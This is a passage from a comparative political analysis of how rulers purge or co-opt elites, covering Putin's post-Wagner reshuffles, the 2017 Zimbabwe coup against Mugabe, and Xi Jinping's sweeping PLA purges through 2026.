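The Defence Ministry took over most of Wagner's equipment and moved its African operations into the Africa Corps, the force that later helped protect Niger's ruler. Surovikin lost command of the aerospace forces. But Putin kept dividing armed force among rivals. Putin's former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, who headed the National Guard, announced after the mutiny that his troops would receive tanks and heavy weapons.

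### The Defence Ministry after Shoigu

Putin kept Shoigu in office for almost eleven months after the mutiny, perhaps because dismissing him at once would have looked like a concession. In May 2024 Putin replaced him with Andrei Belousov, an economist, and made Shoigu secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) treats this as a typical reshuffle by a ruler who rarely dismisses anyone. Shoigu kept a high rank but lost control of soldiers, contracts and military appointments.

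His subordinates did worse. The arrests began in April 2024, a few weeks before he moved, with his deputy Timur Ivanov.

| Official | Former post at the ministry | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timur Ivanov | Deputy minister | In prison since his arrest; sentenced to 13 years in 2025 |
| Yuri Kuznetsov | Head of personnel | Sentenced to 12 years in September 2026 |
| Ruslan Tsalikov | First deputy minister | Sentenced to 10 years in November 2026 |

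Tsalikov was the closest to Shoigu. He had followed Shoigu from the Emergencies Ministry to the Moscow regional government and then to the Defence Ministry, according to Meduza's *Russia's former deputy defense minister gets 10 years for corruption* (2026). The court convicted him of embezzlement, money laundering and taking bribes, and awarded the ministry 6.5 billion roubles. Prosecutors had asked for 18 years.

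The officials may well have been guilty, since money had been disappearing from the ministry for years. Putin also had good reason to want its budget under control during a long war, and appointing an economist fits that aim. But officials elsewhere stole too, and investigators chose to concentrate on people who had worked for Shoigu. Whatever Putin intended, the prosecutions broke up a network Shoigu had built over decades, while his new post gave him something to lose if he objected. This combination of a reshuffle at the top and a purge below it is close to capture.

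The convicted men have few ways out of prison. Russia lets many prisoners leave jail to fight in Ukraine, as Prigozhin's recruits did. Ivanov asked to do the same, but an appeal judge turned him down in July 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Court Rejects Jailed Former Deputy Defense Minister's Bid to Fight* (2026).

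## Mugabe and the Zimbabwean army, 2017

On 6 November 2017, President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to stop him from becoming the next president. Unlike Putin, who prosecuted Shoigu's subordinates and left Shoigu with a title, Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa while Mnangagwa's allies still commanded the army. The dismissal led to Mugabe's resignation fifteen days later, at age 93 and after 37 years in power, and to Mnangagwa becoming president within three weeks.

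### Soldiers in the ruling party

The Zimbabwe African National Union–Patriotic Front, or ZANU-PF, grew out of the war against white-minority rule in what was then Rhodesia. Its guerrilla army was ZANLA, and a rival movement had ZIPRA. From early on, the guerrillas helped decide who led the party. In 1975 fighters in Tanzanian camps rejected the party's leader, Ndabaningi Sithole, which opened the way for Mugabe. After independence in 1980, veterans of both forces joined the new national army, where former ZANLA fighters soon outnumbered the others.

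ZANU-PF had a wartime principle that politics should lead the gun, but in practice the generals protected Mugabe from electoral defeat. In 2002 their commander announced that the military would support only politicians who upheld the values of the liberation struggle. When Mugabe lost the first round of the 2008 presidential election, officers organised violence against opposition voters before the run-off. Their support helped him stay in office until they removed him in 2017.

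By 2015 two factions were competing to succeed Mugabe. Many senior officers and war veterans supported Mnangagwa. His opponents, known as Generation 40 or G40, were mostly politicians who had not fought in the liberation war, among them the ministers Jonathan Moyo and Saviour Kasukuwere and Mugabe's wife, Grace. Mugabe had encouraged both sides. In December 2014 he purged his vice-president Joice Mujuru, gave Mnangagwa a vice-presidency and promoted several G40 figures. The purge was fairly safe for him because the strongest remaining faction gained from it.

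### Why the generals felt threatened

Tendi's *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe's 2017 Military Coup* draws on interviews with officers, ministers and the two civilians who mediated between Mugabe and the army. Tendi finds that the generals resented the demotion of war veterans, feared for their own positions and had lost respect for the ailing president, and that some also wanted to govern.

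Mugabe gave the commanders good reason to be afraid. In July 2017 he said publicly that he would retire the military leadership. Several officers also worried about prosecution over diamond mining and a state farming programme that soldiers helped to run. In October Mugabe made Ignatius Chombo finance minister, and some officers suspected that Chombo's job was to collect evidence against them. One officer told Tendi that commanders were driving around with AK-47s in the boots of their cars two weeks before the coup.

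The most ambitious general was Constantino Chiwenga, who commanded the defence forces. In 2014 an officer told Tendi that Chiwenga planned to serve as Mnangagwa's vice-president and then succeed him. This is better evidence than most of the interviews provide, because the officer said it three years before the coup and so could not have been influenced by hindsight.

### From the dismissal to the resignation

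On 4 November, part of the crowd at a rally in Bulawayo booed Grace Mugabe. Robert Mugabe blamed Mnangagwa and dismissed him two days later. Chiwenga was in China on official business, so his stand-in, General Philip Sibanda, had two soldiers help Mnangagwa escape towards Mozambique.

When Chiwenga flew home around 12 November, police reportedly tried to arrest him at the airport, but soldiers sent by Sibanda stopped them. It is unclear who ordered the arrest, but the attempt convinced nervous officers that they would be purged too.

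The generals had asked to see Mugabe on the morning of 13 November. He refused and held his usual press briefing with his staff instead. That afternoon Chiwenga appeared before reporters with dozens of senior officers. He demanded an end to the purge of party members who had fought in the war, and warned that the military "will not hesitate to step in".

On the night of 14 November a few hundred soldiers moved into Harare, the capital. They confined Mugabe to his house, occupied the state broadcaster and raided the homes of Chombo, Jonathan Moyo and Kasukuwere. Early the next morning Major General Sibusiso Moyo told television viewers that the army was targeting only "criminals" around the president.

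War veterans organised a huge march in support of the army on 18 November. The next day ZANU-PF's Central Committee removed Mugabe as party leader, chose Mnangagwa to replace him and gave Mugabe until noon on 20 November to resign the presidency. Mugabe went on television that evening, with generals beside him, but did not resign. Parliament began impeachment proceedings on 21 November, and he resigned while members were still debating. Mnangagwa took the oath of office on 24 November.

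*Mnangagwa vs Chiwenga* (Ray 2026) calls Mnangagwa's dismissal the spark for the coup. Tendi thinks the trigger was Mugabe's refusal to meet the generals a week later, because they were open to a deal until then. His main witness for this is George Charamba, Mugabe's spokesman, who later worked for Mnangagwa and had reason to suggest that Mugabe had left the army no choice. Even if Charamba is right, the generals had asked for the meeting because of the purge. Mugabe might have stayed in power by promising to leave them alone, but they had little reason to believe him.

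### How the officers coordinated

The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem in which soldiers join whichever side they expect to win. According to Tendi, Singh found that coups led by generals succeed 68 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those led by middle-ranking officers and 32 per cent for those led by junior soldiers. One advantage generals have is that they can meet without arousing suspicion.

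Chiwenga used this advantage on 13 November, when he called the main army and air force commanders to a security meeting. According to an officer Tendi quotes, Chiwenga said that an attempt to dismiss or arrest any of them would be an attack on all of them, and asked whether they were together. They shouted that they were, so he learned in one meeting what Brezhnev had needed months of private conversations to learn about his colleagues.

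Tendi argues that Singh underrates political belief, because the officers acted together out of loyalty to the liberation struggle. Some of them had little else in common. Chiwenga and the air force commander, Perrance Shiri, had long been on bad terms. Sibanda had fought for ZIPRA, and Chiwenga mocked him as "the Brit" because British military trainers admired him. Tendi also points out that Major General Moyo spent almost all of his six-minute broadcast justifying the operation and did not claim that resistance was hopeless, although Singh's theory predicts that he would.

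The lack of a counter-coup fits both explanations, so it does not settle the argument. Officers who cared nothing for the struggle would also have stayed loyal to Chiwenga once they heard that everyone else agreed. The police chief, Augustine Chihuri, was a war veteran too, but he opposed Mnangagwa. He blamed Mnangagwa's department for having him jailed and tortured on false charges in 1978. War service probably also mattered in a more practical way, because the commanders had known one another for decades. Chiwenga had led either the army or the whole defence forces since 1994, whereas Stalin's generals typically changed posts after less than a year.

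### Why no other force stopped them

The police and the Central Intelligence Organisation (CIO), Mugabe's civilian intelligence service, were rivals to the army, but neither had tanks or armoured vehicles. The army moved against both at once, seizing the police armoury at Chikurubi and rounding up CIO officers to disarm them. At least one CIO officer died, and soldiers tortured others.

Some generals later alleged that Happyton Bonyongwe, a former CIO chief who had just become justice minister, had asked Shiri to help the police reverse the coup. Bonyongwe denied it and said he too had wanted Mugabe to hand power to someone from the war generation. Tendi believes him, partly because the police would have stood little chance against the army.

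The Presidential Guard was better placed to protect Mugabe, but its commander, Anselem Sanyatwe, was a close associate of Chiwenga and sided with him, and some of its soldiers took part in the operation. A separate guard unit can act as a counterweight only if its commander does not, in practice, answer to the people the unit is supposed to watch. Chiwenga also controlled military intelligence, which had been spying on civilians since about 2009, so he probably knew more about Mugabe's plans than Mugabe knew about his.

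### Why they denied it was a coup

The African Union can suspend a government that takes power by force, and Zimbabwe's southern African neighbours are also hostile to coups. Major General Moyo therefore called Mugabe "His Excellency" and insisted that the army had not taken over. On 17 November the generals let Mugabe preside at a university graduation ceremony. Neither the African Union nor the southern African regional bloc punished them.

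The army's intervention was a coup by most definitions, including Powell and Thyne's. Zimbabwe's constitution lets only the president deploy the army, and Mugabe had not done so. But on the day of Mnangagwa's inauguration, a High Court judge ruled that the army had acted lawfully.

Because the generals denied staging a coup and still treated Mugabe as the lawful president, they needed his signature to remove him, and he used this to hold out for a week. The party and parliament gave them another way to remove him that looked legal, but the Central Committee had shown no sign of deposing him before soldiers surrounded his house.

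### What the removal achieved

The officers had protected themselves and ended a presidency that many Zimbabweans hated. Mugabe retired after the coup and died in 2019. ZANU-PF stayed in power, and the new government gave several coup leaders civilian posts. Chiwenga became vice-president and, for a time, defence minister. Sibusiso Moyo became foreign minister, and Shiri became agriculture minister.

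Many people who marched with the soldiers in November 2017 supported the opposition. On 1 August 2018, two days after a presidential election that officials said Mnangagwa had narrowly won, soldiers in Harare opened fire during opposition protests and six people died. An official commission of inquiry, led by a former South African president, concluded that the use of live ammunition was unjustified.

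### Mnangagwa and Chiwenga since the coup

Many observers believe that Mnangagwa promised in 2017 to step aside for Chiwenga in 2028, when his own second term was due to end. Nyangani and Shamu's *CAB3 kills Chiwenga, ED pact* refers to a pact between them, but neither man has published any terms. If Mnangagwa did make the promise, Chiwenga could enforce it only through the army, but he had given up his command to become vice-president.

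Mnangagwa has since changed the leadership of every major armed service. *President Mnangagwa celebrates ZDF Day* (Kamba, 2026) reproduces an August 2026 speech in which Mnangagwa greeted the current commanders.

| Force | Head in November 2017 | Head in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence forces | Chiwenga | Matatu |
| Army | Sibanda | Tapfumaneyi |
| Air force | Shiri | Nzvede |
| Police | Chihuri | Mutamba |

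Mnangagwa moved several of the coup's leaders into posts without troops, though some turnover is normal over nine years. Sanyatwe had risen to command the army when Mnangagwa made him sports minister. Kawadza (2026), in *Mnangagwa names nine new ambassadors, Rugeje posted to Egypt*, reports that Engelbert Rugeje, an army chief of staff in 2017, became ambassador to Egypt in November 2026. The Standard's *Massive CIO shake-up amid rising tensions* linked a big shake-up of the CIO in July to growing political strain. These reshuffles were safer than Mugabe's purge because they came one at a time and left each man with something to lose.

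With fewer of Chiwenga's allies in command, Mnangagwa began trying to extend his time in office. ZANU-PF backed the idea in October 2025, and the constitutional amendment reached the Senate in June 2026, where it needed 54 votes. ZimLive's *Senate passes constitutional amendments to extend Mnangagwa's term* (2026) explains that ZANU-PF had 33 senators and could usually count on 18 traditional chiefs and two representatives of disabled people, which left it one vote short. The amendment passed by 75 votes to 4 because most opposition senators supported it. Their leader had taken control of the opposition party with help from ZANU-PF and the courts, and had filled vacant seats with his own followers.

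Mnangagwa signed the amendment on 7 July. It lengthens presidential and parliamentary terms from five years to seven, delays the 2028 election until 2030 and lets parliament instead of voters choose the president. The legislators who passed it extended their own terms by two years. Mnangagwa, who had pledged to leave office in 2028, called the change a collective decision, according to Business Insider SA's *Mnangagwa defends Zimbabwe's term extension after once pledging to leave office* (2026). The Standard's *Ex-generals vow to fight 'vulgar' 2030 law* reported that some retired generals promised to fight the law.

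Chiwenga fought back inside the party by persuading the Politburo to block resolutions extending Mnangagwa's party leadership, according to The Zimbabwean's *Mnangagwa wins the latest round of Zimbabwe's succession battle* (2026). Mnangagwa's side then had the resolutions proposed from the floor of October's party conference, which outranks the Politburo, much as Khrushchev had appealed to the Central Committee in 1957. The conference kept Mnangagwa as leader until 2030 and made him the only candidate at the next leadership congress, which it postponed from 2027 to 2029. Chiwenga reminded delegates that the events of 2017 had been meant to correct what was rotten, and asked, "Are we not repeating the same mistakes?"

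That same week Mnangagwa brought Kudakwashe Tagwirei, a close ally and newly appointed minister, into the Politburo. *Mnangagwa promotes Tagwirei, demotes Obert Mpofu in Zanu PF shake-up* (2026) describes Tagwirei as a possible successor. If Tagwirei were chosen, Chiwenga could no longer expect to succeed Mnangagwa.

Nobody outside the army seems to know how many officers would still follow Chiwenga. David Coltart, the opposition mayor of Bulawayo, told the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, that Chiwenga would not have spoken so boldly without some important military support. The journalist Hopewell Chin'ono thought a coup unlikely but possible, and said Chiwenga was finished without the army. Officers who might support him don't know how many others would, and he can no longer call them all to a meeting.

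Mnangagwa had still not dismissed Chiwenga by early December 2026 and continued to offer him favours, perhaps because he remembers that the army turned on Mugabe after Mugabe dismissed a vice-president with military allies. That month Chiwenga turned down a $540,000 Range Rover, one of a fleet for Politburo members, and suggested that the money go to a hospital, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwean Vice President Rejects President's Half-A-Million Car Gift* (2026).

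## Xi Jinping and China's party and military command, 2012 to 2026

Xi Jinping removed five of the six generals who sat with him on China's Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. He had become general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the commission in November 2012, and president in March 2013. He took over a system in which other serving and retired leaders still influenced decisions.

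### The power sharing Xi inherited

After Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successors tried to make one-man rule harder. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. From 2002, members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top seven to nine leaders, retired at a party congress if they were 68 or older. Most members ran their own policy area, and the general secretary needed broad agreement among them for big decisions. Retired leaders also influenced appointments. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002 but stayed on as chairman of the military commission for two years, which weakened Hu.

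These norms were weaker than they looked. The two-term limit applied only to the largely ceremonial presidency, not to the leadership of the party or the army. The retirement age was unwritten, and leaders had used it against each other. By most accounts, Jiang, then 71, used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival in 1997. In 2002 a new limit of 68 forced out another senior leader who had just reached that age. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader of the 1980s, was never general secretary or president, yet he and other party elders removed two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989.

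The army had its own upheaval after soldiers crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. John Culver describes it in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The half-brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing tried to purge or sideline generals who had opposed using the army. By mid-1992, six of the seven regional commanders had lost their posts, and the commission had shrunk from ten members to four. Deng's side then removed both Yangs from their military positions.

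The orderly period that followed had only two leadership changes, in 2002 and 2012. Torigian's argument that communist parties have ambiguous rules and nobody neutral to enforce them applies here too. Jiang and Hu probably followed the norms because neither was strong enough to ignore his colleagues.

### How Xi consolidated power

Xi began with an anti-corruption campaign. Its most prominent civilian target was Zhou Yongkang, who had overseen the police, courts and intelligence services until he retired from the Standing Committee in 2012. By convention the party did not prosecute people of that rank, but it expelled Zhou in December 2014, and a court sentenced him to life in prison the next year.

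Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong had been the two top generals under Hu. The party expelled Xu in 2014, and he died of cancer before he could stand trial. Guo received a life sentence in 2016. Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, notes that Jiang had appointed both men. In March 2015 the authorities published a list of 31 current or former generals they had punished, most of them from less senior posts. Xi may have lacked the strength to attack the serving high command, or may have needed its help with his next step.

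That step was a reorganisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in 2015 and 2016. Four General Departments had long dominated the PLA, and their heads sat on the commission beside the service chiefs. Xi replaced the departments with fifteen smaller bodies, turned seven military regions into five theatre commands and later cut the commission from eleven members to seven. Orders now went straight from the commission to the theatres, bypassing the service chiefs, who kept their headquarters but no longer directed operations. The change also made military sense, because the old structure suited a land army better than one preparing to fight at sea and in the air.

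In March 2018 the legislature abolished presidential term limits by 2,958 votes to 2. The legal effect was small, since Xi's more important posts had no term limits, but the change showed that he did not intend to leave in 2023. The party congress five months earlier had promoted no obvious successor. On Meng's argument, the lack of a successor deprived other leaders of someone to unite behind.

At the party congress in October 2022, Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the Standing Committee with allies. Almost everyone around him now owed him their position. Two members who were not his protégés, Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, left at 67, while General Zhang Youxia stayed on as a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission at 72. The other vice-chairman Xi chose, He Weidong, had not even been an alternate member of the Central Committee, the body of several hundred officials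 that formally elects the party's leaders.

### Technology entrepreneurs after 2020

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day. Ma stayed out of public view for about three months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). In 2023 a restructuring cut Ma's voting rights in Ant from more than half to about 6 per cent.

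The authorities also opened a data-security review of the ride-hailing firm Didi two days after it listed in New York in 2021, and later fined it about 8 billion yuan. A government order in July 2021 wiped out most of the private tutoring industry. The founders of ByteDance and Pinduoduo gave up their top posts the same year. State-backed investors bought 1 per cent stakes, which can carry a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

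The state had reasonable grounds for regulating these firms. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2 per cent on its own books, so banks bore most of the risk. But regulators had already approved the share sale, and they stopped it within days of Ma's speech. Whatever the motives, the result was capture. Unlike Khodorkovsky, Ma stayed out of prison and remained a billionaire, and most other founders kept large stakes in their companies. But they had all learned to avoid public disagreement.

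The crackdown weakened private investment and left young people with fewer jobs. By 2023 officials were promising to support private firms, so business owners may have had some leverage simply because the economy needed them. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs, including the founder of DeepSeek. AI companies like DeepSeek could become a new base of support for the party.

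### The military purge since 2023

Xi's second purge of the PLA began in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and reached the top of the command within three years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Xi replaces the leaders of the Rocket Force |
| October 2023 | Li Shangfu loses his post as defence minister |
| June 2024 | The party expels Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe |
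| November 2024 | The defence ministry announces the suspension of Miao Hua, who ran political work and appointments |
| March 2025 | He Weidong appears in public for the last time |
| October 2025 | The party expels He, Miao and seven other officers |
| 24 January 2026 | The defence ministry announces investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff |
| May 2026 | Li and Wei receive suspended death sentences |
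| 28 August 2026 | The legislature removes Zhang and Liu from the state Central Military Commission |
| 21 September 2026 | The Politburo approves their expulsion from the party and the armed forces |
| 29 October 2026 | The Central Committee confirms 33 expulsions |

Sentences like those of May 2026, reported in The Jakarta Post's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes two generals* (2026), are usually commuted to life imprisonment. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) explains that the party and the state each have a Central Military Commission on paper, but the two work as one institution. By the end of August, Zhang and Liu had formally lost only their state seats. The party expelled them the following month, as Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) announced.

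The 33 expulsions in October were a record for a single meeting of the Central Committee, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). Sixteen of the 33 were from the military, according to 愛傳媒's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026). The civilians included Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang. The party has now removed 37 of the 205 full members elected in 2022, and only 162 attended the October meeting, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026).

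Only two of the commission's seven seats remain filled. Xi is chairman, and the sole vice-chairman is Zhang Shengmin, who is known for investigating other officers. Zhang joined the Politburo at the October meeting (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). He is a political officer who has never held a major operational command.

Nobody outside the leadership knows whether any of these men considered resisting, but it would have been difficult. Each senior commander works beside a political commissar of similar rank, whose job is to keep the unit loyal to the party. A commander who wanted to move troops against Xi would have had to win over or bypass his commissar. The arrests also came in stages, and Zhang may even have welcomed the removal of He Weidong, whom many analysts regarded as his rival. The Soviet Central Committee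 had decided Khrushchev's fate, but China's only confirmed Zhang's expulsion, nine months after he came under investigation.

### Counting the missing officers

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 101 generals, lieutenant generals and naval equivalents who were purged or potentially purged between 2022 and 20 February 2026. The authorities officially purged 36 of them. The researchers classed the other 65 as missing or potentially purged because they had not appeared at important meetings they would normally attend. The count excludes lower ranks, for which there is too little public information.

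Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that level later, 41 were purged or potentially purged. The same was true of 29 of the 35 whom Xi had promoted since 2020. Taylor Fravel calculated that the purge had affected about 52 per cent of the PLA's roughly 176 most senior positions.

An absence is weaker evidence of a purge than an expulsion, since an officer may be ill or may return after an investigation. The defence minister, Dong Jun, seems to have been investigated and cleared, and a former head of the Central Theatre Command disappeared and then reappeared. But many of the suspicions have proved correct. By February, the party had formally expelled only one theatre commander. The October list added two more, Huang Ming and Wang Haijiang.

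The figure of 52 per cent is not comparable to the 53 per cent of general-grade officers whom Stalin's state killed or imprisoned. Fravel counted posts at the very top of the Chinese military, while Zakharov and Sonin counted individual Soviet officers, down to brigade commanders. Many of the Chinese officers may also only have been dismissed.

### Why Xi purged his own generals

Corruption in the PLA was real. Officers bought promotions, and the Rocket Force had been buying equipment through crooked deals since its creation in 2015. The early arrests fit an effort to clean up that system. Wuthnow studied 43 officers whom the Pentagon listed as purged by December 2025. Of the 15 purged before June 2024, 13 came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys the military's equipment. That month Xi told senior officers to widen the fight against corruption, and 21 of the next 25 came from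 other parts of the military.

Thomas Christensen, writing in the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge against Zhang a red herring, because everyone near the top of the PLA had paid bribes, taken them or looked away. As in Saudi Arabia and Russia, guilt may explain why a man could be arrested but not why the ruler chose him.

Wuthnow argues that Xi purged officers whose failings endangered his goals for 2027, the PLA's centenary. American officials say Xi has told the army to be capable of invading Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, by that year. Most of those purged after June 2024 were operational commanders, responsible for their forces' readiness. Several had served under He Weidong when he ran the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, and Wuthnow suggests that inspectors may have found faked or substandard training there. Such findings would explain the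 breadth of the purge, but the evidence of fakery is circumstantial. Wuthnow also argues that Xi, unlike Stalin, spared most of his senior officers. That looks less convincing given the CSIS count, which includes more than twice as many officers as the Pentagon's list.

Another theory is that rival factions were fighting for control. Miao and He had both served in the 31st Group Army in Fujian province, opposite Taiwan, and many analysts thought that Zhang led a competing group. Eighteen of the 43 officers had worked with or near He, and ten had a similar link to Miao. But only four had served in the 31st Group Army, and the political commissar who worked beside He for three years remained free. If Zhang's faction did win, its advantage was brief, because Zhang came under investigation three months after He's expulsion.

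*Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang 2026) argues that the two men disagreed over military readiness. Tang compares the army newspaper's editorials on the two vice-chairmen. The editorial on He Weidong accused him of betraying his beliefs, while the one on Zhang and Liu said they had "trampled" on Xi's authority over the army and damaged its fighting capability. In a November 2025 article, Zhang had also written of making major improvements in joint operations, in which the services fight together, before 2035, whereas Xi wanted a basic capability by 2027. Tang concludes that Zhang thought the 2027 deadline unrealistic and resisted it.

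The gap between the two timetables is the strongest part of this argument, though Zhang may only have been describing different stages of the same plan. The editorials are weaker evidence, because the party chooses its words to justify a decision it has already made. Tang took the absence of language about private greed in January as a sign that corruption was not the main issue. But in September state media accused Zhang and Liu of crimes involving "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). The same announcement included a charge of forming cliques, which an analyst quoted in Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (2026) called unprecedented.

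The last explanation is that Xi distrusts anyone powerful enough to threaten him, including people he promoted. The political scientist Guoguang Wu calls this a "Stalin logic", in which the ruler keeps purging to stay safe. It fits Zhang Youxia well, since he was the son of a revolutionary general, had fought in Vietnam, had known Xi for decades, and became the dominant soldier on the commission after He Weidong's removal. Xi kept Zhang Shengmin, who ran the investigations, much as Stalin kept Voroshilov. Xi also had reason to want a weaker high command before the congress due in the second half of 2027, where most observers expect him to take a fourth term. Wuthnow objects that few of the other fallen officers had close ties to Zhang Youxia, but a ruler who fears unknown plotters would also purge officers outside Zhang's circle.

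Xi's distrust could explain why so many of his own appointees fell, but so could corruption, if Miao's department had been selling the promotions that Xi approved.

These explanations overlap. A general who openly doubts the ruler's deadline is also challenging his authority, and Christensen suspects that disloyalty versus poor performance is a false choice. On present evidence, a genuine scandal in the Rocket Force probably started the purge, and distrust best explains why it reached Zhang.

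### What evidence would help

Wuthnow's data cover only officers who fell. The 18 with links to He are hard to interpret without knowing how many surviving officers had similar links. Researchers would need career data on the whole senior officer corps, like the data Zakharov and Sonin assembled for the Red Army.

If factions drove the purge, an officer's risk of being purged should rise sharply when his patron falls, and members of the winning group should get the vacant posts. If corruption drove it, officers in purchasing and personnel should be at greater risk than others of the same rank, and equally corrupt officers should be punished equally whatever their connections. Investigators' files could help show this, but the party is unlikely to publish them.

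If the dispute was over readiness, it should have left traces in training plans and commission minutes, and Zhang's successors should now be moving faster towards joint exercises. If Xi distrusts any powerful general, he will probably purge the officers he promoted in 2025 and 2026, even when they perform well, and avoid leaving anyone in a key command for long. This last prediction may be the easiest to check, because outsiders can see who appears at meetings.

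### Command, honest advice and a war over Taiwan

In February 2026, confirmed appointees held only 11 of the 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined. Acting officers held 23, 12 appeared vacant, and the researchers had no information about the other 6. By August, newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to fill many other posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) describes how observers identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at the October plenum.

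Routine operations have continued. Chinese forces were more active around Taiwan and in the South China Sea in 2025 than in 2024, and Suyash Desai found about as many exercises near the Indian border. Complicated operations seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within four days of a perceived provocation, but in 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December. The April drill was smaller and looked improvised. The Eastern Theatre Command had no commander for nine months of 2025. It got one in December and held a much better exercise a week later. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6. Political considerations could also explain the delays, and two exercises a year is a small sample.

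The purge's effect on the advice Xi gets is harder to observe. Christensen worries that if Zhang was purged partly for saying the army would not be ready, his successors will report only good news and Xi will become overconfident. Only one general is left on the commission, so fewer people can contradict Xi. But if Wuthnow is right that commanders were already faking their training results, Xi was not getting honest reports before the purge either. Inspectors who punish false reporting could improve his information, but only if officers fear them more than they fear disappointing Xi.

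The analysts in the CSIS collection agree that the purge makes an invasion of Taiwan harder in the short run. Bonny Lin thinks any large campaign would be "incredibly difficult" with so many vacancies. Fravel expects a slow recovery, because officers normally spend three to five years in a grade before promotion and the purge has removed more than a third of the candidates for the next level. He says a blockade would also be difficult.

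Christensen disagrees about the blockade. He thinks China could impose one relatively easily and has practiced for years, and that Xi could call it off and still claim success, whereas a failed invasion would be a disaster for him. Culver also thinks China can punish Taiwan in ways that don't require a tightly coordinated high command. If they are right, Xi's doubts about his army make an invasion less likely but don't make Taiwan much safer from other kinds of attack.

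Wuthnow is more worried about the years after 2027. The new generals will be better educated and more used to modern weapons than the men they replace, and Xi may trust them more. They may also be less able to restrain him if he becomes as optimistic about war as Putin was before invading Ukraine. In his separate essay, Wuthnow doubts that the purge has cured the PLA's corruption, because the army still investigates itself. Xi could therefore come to believe that his forces are ready without having a reliable way to check.

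## How the seven cases compare, and what data on many dictatorships show

Xi is one of three rulers in the seven cases who still held power in early December 2026.

| Ruler | Armed force outside his control | Could elites meet without him? | Main methods | Who replaced those removed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin | Trotsky's Red Army, until 1925 | Yes in the 1920s, hardly by 1937 | Shifting alliances, then purges | Newly trained engineers, junior officers | Died in office, 1953 |
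| Khrushchev | Army and KGB, whose chiefs chose sides | Yes | Demotion, reorganisation | Officials he had promoted | Removed, 1964 |
| Hitler | Army, until 1938 | Yes, but the generals did not act together | Murder, payments, dismissal, bypass | Compliant officers and Hitler himself | Defeated in war, 1945 |
| Mohammed bin Salman | Interior ministry and National Guard, until 2017 | Yes at first, but they did not unite | Royal decrees, detention, bypass | His brothers and junior princes | In power |
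| Putin | Wagner, until 2023 | Only informally | Prosecution, seizure, reshuffles | Friends, state firms, technocrats | In power |
| Mugabe | Army under Chiwenga | Yes | Purging one faction at a time | Politicians from the rival faction | Removed, 2017 |
| Xi | None known | No sign that they did | Corruption cases, reorganisation | His own appointees | In power |

Elites removed a ruler in three episodes: the Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964, the Soviet Presidium removed Khrushchev that year, and Zimbabwe's generals removed Mugabe in 2017. Each time, the ruler's opponents could confer without him, and the main armed forces supported them or stood aside. Hitler's early years fit this pattern least, because the generals could have acted against him in 1933 but shared many of his aims.

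Rulers who lasted tended to attack one group at a time, while other elites gained from it or felt safe. Khrushchev also dealt with his rivals separately, from Beria in 1953 to Zhukov in 1957, but he then threatened the posts of much of the party elite at once.

Most of the rulers filled vacancies with people who owed them their careers, presumably hoping for loyalty. Khrushchev's protégé Brezhnev nevertheless helped lead the plot against him. Appointing his own people does not seem to have reassured Xi, since most of the generals he promoted after 2020 have been removed or have stopped appearing in public.

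Seven rulers are too few to test these patterns, and they are famous partly because their stories are extreme. Several researchers have therefore collected data on many more dictatorships.

### Do rulers purge when they are most afraid?

A ruler has most reason to purge his officers when he fears a coup, but that is also when a purge is most dangerous. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army took control of the country within 17 hours. Sudduth (2016) argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers therefore purge when elites are temporarily too weak to respond.

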